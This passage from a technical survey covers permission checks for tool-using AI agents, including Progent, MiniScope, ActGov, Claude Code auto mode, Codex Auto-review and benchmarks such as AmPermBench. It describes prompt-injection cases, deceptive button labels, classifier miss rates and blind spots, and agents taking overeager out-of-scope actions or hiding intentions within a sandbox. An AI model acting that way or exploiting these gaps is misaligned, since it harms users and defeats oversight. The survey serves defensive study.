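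P₂ is the weakest policy in the sequence. Until the agent learns the user's Slack name, it can send a Slack message to anyone, because nobody yet knows which recipient to specify. A more cautious approver could allow only the lookup at first, then approve Slack messages once the agent has found the name.

### Monotonic confinement

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between one approved expansion and the next, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink:

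A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

The guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes updates, because the comparison does not depend on that model's judgement. Conseca has no equivalent, but it never updates its policy from untrusted data.

The solver has no earlier policy to compare the first one with. Suppose a user asks an agent to "deal with my inbox" and the model writes a first policy that allows sending mail to anyone. That policy would also allow forwarding a message in response to an injected request. Every later policy could keep the permission without counting as an expansion. A person can review the first policy, but that adds work to every task.

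The solver also cannot distinguish good reasons for an expansion from bad ones. In the example, the legitimate request for Slack access and the malicious request for email access both came from the text of an email. If the approver accepts the malicious one, email access becomes part of the baseline for later comparisons.

Progent does not cover attacks that need no new permission, such as a web page that leads an agent to book a particular hotel from several valid options. It also does not cover attacks that need no tool call because the attacker only wants the agent to give the user a false answer. Progent's proxy mode, which sits between an existing agent and its external tools, cannot check tools built into the agent itself.

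Progent can combine its changing task policy with "generic" policies, which people write by hand and keep fixed across tasks. A call that a generic policy forbids stays forbidden, whatever the task policy allows. The paper expresses this as A(P_generic, P) ⊆ A(P_generic), meaning that the combination never allows more than the generic policy alone. The formula does not follow from the paper's algorithm, because calls that the generic policy does not mention go to the task policy, which may allow them. An organization that needs a firm limit must therefore write explicit forbid rules.

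### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. They report that the agent completed about as many tasks as without a defence.

In these runs, however, the approver accepted every expansion, to represent a careless user. Monotonic confinement restricts only unapproved expansions, so it could not have stopped anything. The low attack success rates instead show that GPT-4o usually wrote suitable policies, even after it had read injected text. A separate set of AgentDojo runs compared four approver settings:

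| Setting | Treatment of the first policy | Treatment of expansions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | Accepted | None proposed | 2.5% |
| Reject all | Accepted | Rejected | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Accept all | Accepted | Accepted | 1.0% |
| Human review | Reviewed | Reviewed | 0% |

The first policy alone prevented most of the attacks, because many AgentDojo requests make the goal clear from the start. Allowing updates improved both security and task completion over a fixed policy, even when the approver accepted every update. The human review result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who never grants unrestricted access to a payment tool and always rejects a malicious address.

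Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions that needed approval. Because this is a share of updates rather than tasks, one long task could still produce several approval requests. The AgentDojo runs also used a hand-written generic policy that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools. Without it, the agent might have needed more expansions to gather information.

The ASB runs used no hand-written rules. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

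Results varied with the model that wrote the policies, but attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5 per cent for every model they tried. Attack success rose only slightly when they tried three attacks designed to make the policy writer grant extra permissions, with every expansion still accepted. These tests left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, since Progent does not claim to stop them.

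### Choosing from existing permissions

Many online services already have a list of permissions. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an outside program access to an account without revealing the password. Each OAuth scope is a fixed permission, such as reading mail, that covers a set of the service's functions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes instead of new rules. The agent submits its plan, MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that covers it, and the user decides whether to grant any that are missing. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, as with app permissions on a phone.

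Finding the smallest set is harder than it sounds, because several scopes often cover the same function. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 functions. Suppose a plan needs functions a and b. One scope covers a and one other function, a second covers b and one other function, and a third covers a, b and one other function. Choosing the narrowest scope for each function gives the agent four functions, while the third scope alone gives it three. MiniScope treats this as an optimization problem. If xᵥ is 1 when scope v is chosen and 0 otherwise, it minimizes

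Σ cost(v) · xᵥ,

subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope covers each function in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it covers.

Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, and compared MiniScope with language models that chose the scopes themselves. Proprietary models matched MiniScope's choice 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and open models 20 to 34 per cent. In the worst case, the models' choices covered on average 2.19 times as many functions as necessary. MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to the time each request took.

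They also found that six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services requested more access than their listed actions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read actions but requested scopes covering 50 functions, including deletion, when 32 would have been enough.

Counting functions is a crude measure of risk because it rates a scope with one delete function as less risky than a scope with ten read functions. It also ignores which data a scope covers, so MiniScope treats permission to read public calendar events and permission to read the user's own events as equivalent because both cover the same functions. Developers can supply a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best set is unique. If two sets have the same score, the solver could return either, even if one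 is more dangerous.

MiniScope chooses the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may not match the user's request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email tells the agent to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests full access to Gmail, and only the user can notice that a reply should not need that much access.

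MiniScope could not stop the copy to Bob in the running example, because a scope for sending mail covers messages to both Alice and Bob. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarse level because they feared that users would approve everything without reading if asked about every recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) instead derives permission for specific operations from the user's request. Its system, PAuth, allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack in the paper's tests on AgentDojo and the agent OpenClaw. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a request into such operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may produce broader permissions than the user intended.

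### Learning a policy from recorded runs

AgentGuardian (Abaev et al.) learns its rules from logs of normal use. It groups similar tool inputs and turns each group into a text pattern, with limits on attributes such as length, processing time and time of day. It also records the order in which the agent used its tools. After deployment, each call must match a pattern, stay within the limits and follow a recorded order.

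Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on a research assistant and an IT support agent, using 60 ordinary runs of each to learn the policy. AgentGuardian caught 18 of 20 attempts to mislead the agents and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 new ordinary runs. In another six ordinary runs, the agent's model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and AgentGuardian flagged all six. Because the test included only 20 attempts to mislead the agents, the true miss rate could differ considerably from the observed 10 per cent.

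Logs record what users have done, which can differ from what they are allowed to do. One learned policy allowed file reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, the span of the recorded activity. Half of the wrongly rejected runs had much longer inputs or processing times than the recordings, and the rest used tools in a legitimate order that the recordings did not include.

Learned rules can also be too loose. The pattern learned for writing files accepted any text after ten recorded runs and became much tighter only after 60. Even then, a pattern may not work as intended. The paper describes a sample rule as limiting the research assistant to text files in two folders, but the pattern's third alternative accepts any path without spaces, so the rule does not restrict the assistant to those folders.

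The method assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the recording period, because an attack in the logs could become permitted behaviour. Abaev and colleagues suggest removing rare inputs or having staff review them. Removing rare inputs automatically would also discard unusual but legitimate ones, which the system would later reject.

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes rules based on the tools' specifications, runs of legitimate tasks, and attacks that earlier rules failed to stop. Z3 then looks for any situation in which the rules would violate a fixed safety requirement, such as a ban on sending data in response to an injected instruction. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Once Z3 finds no more violations, administrators review the policy and ActGov freezes it.

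The rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each call, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. At runtime, code works out some of these facts and a language model supplies the others, but ordinary code makes the decision. Z3's proof covers every combination of facts, but it cannot show that the facts are true. If the model labels an attacker's address as one the user supplied, the engine will apply a verified rule to that false fact.

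ActGov held attack success to at most 0.7 per cent on AgentDyn and to zero on AgentDojo across four agent models. For these tests, GPT-5.5 refined the rules over ten rounds with human review. In a fully automatic version with less training data, attack success on AgentDyn was equally low, but usefulness depended heavily on which model wrote the rules. The agent completed 53.3 per cent of tasks with rules from DeepSeek-v4-pro and 28 to 32 per cent with rules from two other models.

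### Too narrow or too broad

A good policy has to satisfy two conditions:

calls the task needs ⊆ A(P) ⊆ calls the user authorized.

If a policy fails the first condition, it is too narrow and the agent can't finish the task. For example, the office assistant can't find Alice's address if its policy omits the directory lookup. A policy that fails the second condition is too broad and could allow an attack or an overeager action. If the assistant may send mail to any address, it may also send the copy to Bob. If the task needs a call that the user has not authorized, no policy can satisfy both conditions.

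Both sets are fairly clear at the start when the request names the records and the recipient. With a request such as "do what Alice's email asks", a policy fixed before the agent reads the email must either leave out calls that may prove necessary or allow many that may not. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much this matters. Their comparison includes Progent, and the following figures are for agents based on DeepSeek-v4-pro:

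| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov, trained on the same benchmark | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, trained on the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The task figures come from runs without an attack. Progent worked well on AgentDojo but blocked most of the work on AgentDyn, where agents often have to take targets and instructions from what they read. Its AgentDyn result should depend heavily on the approver, since rejecting expansions would leave many of these tasks unfinished.

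ActGov did much better on AgentDyn after training on it. Zhang and colleagues split the pairs of user tasks and attacks into training and test halves, so the same user task could appear in both. When ActGov used a policy from the other benchmark, it blocked every attack but also most legitimate work, and it completed fewer tasks than Progent on both benchmarks. ActGov therefore suits an agent that repeats a known set of jobs, while a general assistant needs a way to widen its policy during a task.

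These comparisons are still hard to generalize. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) write in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that systems such as Progent and Conseca are hard to compare because they have no common formal basis. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege in agents. It recommends measuring wrongly denied calls, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

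## Language models as permission checkers

When a permission depends on what the user meant, some products use a second language model to check the proposed call against the user's request and either allow or block it. Much of the published evidence on these checkers is about Claude Code's auto mode and the Auto-review mode of OpenAI's Codex.

### How auto mode routes a call

Users can still write rules that deny certain calls or require a prompt, and these run before the language model does, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Auto mode sorts the remaining calls into three tiers:

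- Tier 1 covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and calls that match the user's own allow rules. These run at once.
- Tier 2 covers file edits inside the project folder. These also run at once, because Anthropic did not want routine coding to wait and users can review edits through version control.
- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the project. A language model called the classifier judges these before they run.

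Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it reads the session and writes a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags a call, the classifier reads the same text again with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. Because only the end of the prompt changes, the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

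The prompt tells the classifier to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script. The classifier compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user authorized. The block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. One exception allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists. Organizations can edit the rules and exceptions and name the repositories, storage and domains they trust. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in.

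In August 2026, Anthropic announced a new category, "hard denies", for actions that the classifier should never approve, even when the user asks. It includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do this, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283.

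### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes all tool output and everything else the agent wrote, including its descriptions of the calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent's justifications cannot influence the classifier. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, and a classifier that read this might allow the deletion. Anthropic also removes tool output, to keep planted instructions away from the classifier. In the office assistant example, a checker like this would read the request to email Alice and the call addressed to Alice and Bob, but not the document's instruction to add Bob. Nothing the user wrote accounts for the second recipient, so the checker should block the call.

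The drawback is that the classifier cannot trace where a value came from. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query result or invented it. The same problem would arise with an address the assistant had looked up for Alice. Anthropic accepted this drawback to protect against injection.

The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to its input, perhaps because a longer transcript gives the agent's own framing more influence. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

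Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context. The classifier now receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work. Auto mode also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent publishes code.

The main agent still reads tool output in full, so auto mode has a separate probe that warns the agent about suspicious text. To succeed, an injection must get past the probe, redirect the agent, and produce a call that the classifier accepts without seeing the injected text. The classifier also reviews the tasks sent to subagents and the results they return.

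### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason in place of a tool result, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode escalates to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead.

This makes false blocks less disruptive, since the agent usually has to retry only once. Still, at a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls in a session has about a one-in-three chance of at least one block.

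### Anthropic's March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary calls and 52 overeager actions from its own employees' sessions. It also used 1,000 synthetic data leaks, many of which were disguised.

| Classifier | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
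| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 20 of them are dangerous (an assumed figure, since Anthropic does not publish the real share). With both stages, the classifier would catch about 17 dangerous calls and miss about 3. It would also block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless calls, so roughly 30 per cent of its blocks would be correct. The first stage alone would miss only about 1 dangerous call, but it would block nearly 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore lets about 800 more harmless calls run, but also about two more dangerous ones.

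The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent, or 2 to 6 missed calls in the example.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had authorized. For example, it identified that a command would overwrite a branch's history, but treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission to run it. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts, and arguably a step back for people who had been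 reviewing every action carefully.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewer model judges only the agent's requests to act outside it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). These requests include network access, edits beyond the permitted folders and some calls to external tools.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

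| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the model | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, calls that match narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox and its policy already permit |
| What the model reads | User messages, tool calls and some facts about the repository | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool outputs |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |

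OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation adds that the reviewer can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It can therefore look up who owns a job before approving its cancellation, which auto mode's classifier can't do. But planted text in a tool's output can also reach the reviewer. The user can override a denial for one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and may still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

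The sandbox limits how much damage a bad review can do, but the reviewer doesn't check actions inside it. An agent with write access to a project folder could delete the user's unsaved work there without a review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox or submit a request that looks harmless.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3 per cent of actions caused by prompt injection that involved remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside services. This rate fell to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to cases that were not serious enough to deny. They don't give the number of test cases.

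They report usability as an approval rate of 99.1 per cent on requests that users had approved. This rate measures agreement with users, so it is only as reliable a guide to false blocks as the users' own decisions.

### The Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs tests

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode. During a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, then tested the classifier again after Anthropic had strengthened it. Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

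That figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier also missed 12 per cent of this set, the new one would miss about 8 per cent, and most of the improvement would have carried over to new attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mostly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public.

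Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates but describes design questions that the pilot raised, including when to intervene. A checker can block a risky change when the agent writes it, before any harm has occurred, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it, which leaves fewer chances to stop it. Auto mode mostly waits, because edits inside the project skip the classifier.

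Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios where a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or leaked data. It ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

These results provide little information about auto mode's classifier, because the same Claude models resisted nearly all attacks without any permission checks, letting through an average of only 0.09 per cent. The test is more informative about Codex. With full access and no review, 19.03 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, and auto-review and the sandbox together cut that rate by more than two-thirds.

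The comparison between products has other weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned it, and the attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent attacks, so with no successes in 72 scenarios, a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent on new scenarios would still be plausible.

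Three weeks after Anthropic published these figures, Willison (2026) relayed an outside researcher's account of a successful attack. The classifier allowed a malware process to start. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the process, but the classifier blocked the command.

### AmPermBench

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode for mistakes that occur without an attacker. They used AmPermBench, a set of 128 ordinary requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each simulated system contained things the user was entitled to change and very similar things the agent had to leave alone. The requests varied in how explicit the instruction was, how many targets it might cover, and whether mistakes would affect a development or a live system.

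Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected at least one target outside the authorized set. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent, and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized actions, or 19.8 per cent.

Part of the miss rate comes from Tier 2, where auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without running the classifier. The agent made 93 of the changes this way, and 51 of them were unauthorized. Ji and colleagues' simulated systems kept their state in such files. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list of stored files instead. On a real cloud service, editing a local list would not normally delete anything. The gap still matters for projects whose files control live systems, such as configuration files that a team uses to manage its servers.

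The classifier also performed poorly on the 160 actions it did judge. It missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorized ones. It seemed more likely to block commands with many targets than a command aimed at one wrong target, although differences between the tasks explain part of that pattern. On live systems, the overall false-block rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent.

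Auto mode only slightly increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7 per cent with no permission checks to 32.8 per cent.

Claude Opus, a language model, used a reference list of permitted targets to decide which actions were unauthorized. A person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44.

### When the rule is stated nowhere

A weak model or missing information could have caused these errors. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the possible causes in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the AmPermBench tasks and recorded every action that reached each product's checker. Software then judged the actions using fixed reference answers, in place of the language model.

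The checkers approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex. They barely distinguished these actions from authorized ones. The checker in Codex, for example, blocked 7 per cent of out-of-scope actions and 10 per cent of authorized ones.

Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions without running them, changing one condition at a time. They first switched to a stronger model from the same company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer every time the second stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

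More context didn't reliably help either. Nine models judged the same 227 actions under a common procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. On average, they missed 58 per cent of out-of-scope actions with the usual input, 62 per cent when they could also read tool outputs, and 59 per cent when they received both tool outputs and each target's current owner and status. The effect varied widely between models. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80 to 56 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36 to 53 per cent.

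The main cause was that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that weren't in the request or the tool outputs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale files for a range of ticket numbers. The reference answer permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Knowing that a file belonged to someone else was therefore not enough to determine that deleting it was out of scope.

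Yang and colleagues repaired this with a scope statement, a sentence added to the request that gives the permitted environment, owner and part of the project. For the stale files, it permitted deletion only of files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the authentication component. It did not list the files themselves. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again:

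| Checker | Out-of-scope actions | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The two figures for Codex come from two runs. Both kinds of error fell in all three products, which the stronger models had not achieved. However, the drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance.

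Context became useful once the scope was stated. Under the common procedure, stating the scope reduced the average miss rate from 58 to 9 per cent, and adding tool outputs reduced it to 2 per cent. Tool outputs helped most with job cancellations, where the command contained only an identifier. Without them, a checker told that the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs could not find out whose job it was. When the scope was stated, adding tool outputs reduced the share of out-of-scope cancellations that the models missed from 60 to 4 per cent. This is a real drawback of Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs, but Anthropic made that decision because the outputs may contain planted text, which the study did not test.

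Codex had a different problem. Its reviewer rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with scope statements, the reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. The fix is to state in the approval rules that low risk does not make up for missing authorization.

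The scope statements also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with these statements, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 per cent in Claude Code, from 34 to 99 per cent in Codex and from 21 to 49 per cent in Qwen Code, where other blocked operations left many tasks unfinished. A clear request may therefore help mostly by changing what the agent proposes, before the permission check.

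The scope statements came from the reference answers, so they were complete and correct. In practice, users would have to write such statements, answer an agent's questions about scope, or rely on a policy that their organization maintains. Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or incorrect statements, or measure how often an agent would have to ask such questions.

A checker could also block an action when the request doesn't say whose files it covers, in line with auto mode's principle about the agent's own choices. But the wording of such a request is the same whether the agent deletes the user's own file or a colleague's, so a checker without the rule would have to block both deletions or allow both.

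*SudoBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when the language model itself decides whether to act. In one pair of cases, a user asks an agent to carry out the action items in a memo, and the right answer depends on whether the memo is authenticated. Without that information, the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Models passed both cases in a pair 5.8 per cent of the time without authorization details and 49 per cent of the time with them. They still failed an average of 37 to 39 per cent of authorized requests, whatever information they had.

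Another approach is to judge an action after observing its effects. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), if the approver blocks a command, the test system rolls it back and returns the reason to the agent. Rollback can undo file changes, but it can't recall an email that has already reached Bob.

### Why the published rates differ

The miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7 to 81 per cent, and the tests behind them measured different things.

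| Test of auto mode | Unauthorized actions tested | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, data leaks | Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after changes | Attacks inserted into real sessions | Not published | 7% |
| Anthropic, overeager actions | Real actions that someone refused or flagged | 52 | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong targets in deliberately vague tasks | 24 | 54% |
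| Ji and colleagues | Wrong targets in the same tasks, including unchecked edits | 142 | 81.0% |

How well a language model checks permissions depends most on the kind of action. Uploading passwords to an unknown website looks wrong whatever the user asked for. In AmPermBench, a wrong action looks almost the same as a right one, but the job or file belongs to someone else.

The labels also differ. Anthropic's set of 52 leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, some of which may also have been hard for a classifier to recognize. AmPermBench's labels apply a fixed rule about ownership and environment, even when the request doesn't mention that rule. Many of the misses it counts are therefore cases where a careful colleague with the same information would also have had to ask.

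Small samples make these results noisy. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The two products' agents also proposed different actions, so the checkers' miss rates, 54 per cent for Claude Code and 93 per cent for Codex, are not directly comparable.

The false-block rates differ for similar reasons. Anthropic's 0.4 per cent comes from everyday tool calls, most of which nobody would question. Ji and colleagues left out read-only actions.

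The most relevant published miss rate for an ordinary programming session is 17 per cent, though its margin of error is wide. The rate is likely to be closer to the AmPermBench results when an agent works on shared infrastructure from a vague request. Ji and colleagues agree that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's.

### The same operation under different permission

The miss rate fell when the stronger model refused to judge Claude Code's actions, but a count of blocked actions does not distinguish these refusals from judgements. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, that separates correct denials from failed reviews.

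The benchmark's main part has 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation and four versions of the evidence about permission. The operation is permitted in two versions and forbidden in the other two. For example, a customer refund is permitted while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A checker that always rejects refunds fails half of the refund cases, and one that approves everything fails half of all cases. Three security specialists labelled the 200 cases independently and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

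Two of the eight checkers made no errors on the 160 test cases. They were Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy. Qwen3Guard, which detects harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. A content filter is a poor substitute for a permission checker because an operation such as a refund can be forbidden without containing anything offensive or dangerous.

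Jing and colleagues then varied the form of the answer. In one version, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to list the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence along with its decision. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but the model correctly denied only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 by default because software could not parse the model's answers. Parsing failures also blocked most of the 80 lawful operations, and only 10 ran.

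Constrained decoding made every answer readable. Still no forbidden operation ran, and 71 lawful ones did. This repaired version completed 13 lawful operations that had failed when the model was simply asked for a decision, but lost 2 that had worked, a delegated refund and an update to a patient's care plan after a handover. In repeated runs with random sampling, most changes from the simple question to the repaired format also gained some lawful requests and lost others. A higher total would not make up for the lost update in a hospital that depends on such handovers, so Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a set of lawful requests in advance and rejecting any change that breaks one of them.

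The benchmark's other part takes 1,215 test requests, 767 lawful and 448 forbidden, from public examples for two policy engines, Cedar and OpenFGA. The models received the full policy and the relevant facts. Qwen3.5-27B denied ten lawful requests and approved one forbidden request, which let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. This accuracy fits Yang and colleagues' finding that checkers do much better when the rules are stated. However, the policy engines supplied the correct answers, so a company with rules this exact does not need a language model to apply them.

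Requiring a second model to approve each request can catch the remaining error, but it can also block lawful requests. The result depends on which models are combined. Adding Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrong approval, but also blocked 171 lawful requests that the first model had approved. Qwen3.5-9B alone approved 261 forbidden requests, and adding Qwen3.5-27B blocked 260 of them while blocking only 8 lawful ones.

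## Asking the user for approval

When rules and models can't determine whether a call is allowed, the controller can ask the user. Unlike every other checker, the user knows what the request meant. A user who sees that the summary is about to go to Bob can stop it without a written policy or scope statement. This only works if the approval prompt names Bob as the recipient and the user reads it.

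### What an approval has to settle

Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant from an approval, which they define as explicit confirmation by the user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. A prompt should therefore show the actual operation that will run and how long the answer lasts, and the answer should apply only to that operation.

If the office assistant's approval prompt reads only "Send the summary?", the user can't see who will receive it. Naming Alice in the prompt doesn't help if the agent can add Bob after the user approves. And if the user chooses "always allow" for the mail tool because the first message was harmless, next week's message to Bob will go out without a prompt.

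SUDP, a system described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties each approval to a standardized description of the operation. A separate program keeps the credentials, so the agent never holds them. That program checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation.

Commercial agents differ in how long a user's answer lasts and whether the user can take it back. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five of them in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that its permissions covered and did not let users approve any in advance. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, let users grant access to a folder but not withdraw it, and an old session still had access when the user reopened it. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner still found that the commercial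 agents were better than research systems at letting users update permissions over time. Of the 21 proposed systems they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Many prompts describe an action in words that come from the model or from the web page the agent is using. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, argue that this defeats the purpose of asking, because an attacker who controls the page can influence both. If ℓ is the page's label for a button and m is the model's text, an ordinary prompt shows the description

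σ = f(ℓ, m).

A web page can label a button "Save draft" when pressing it transfers money. If the approval prompt repeats that label as the description of the action, a user who agrees to save a draft will authorize the transfer.

Their repair, for agents that operate a web browser, builds the description from other sources:

σ = g(θ(a), I),

where θ(a) is the set of true parameters of action a, such as the recipient and the amount, and I is the user's own instruction. The system works in five parts:

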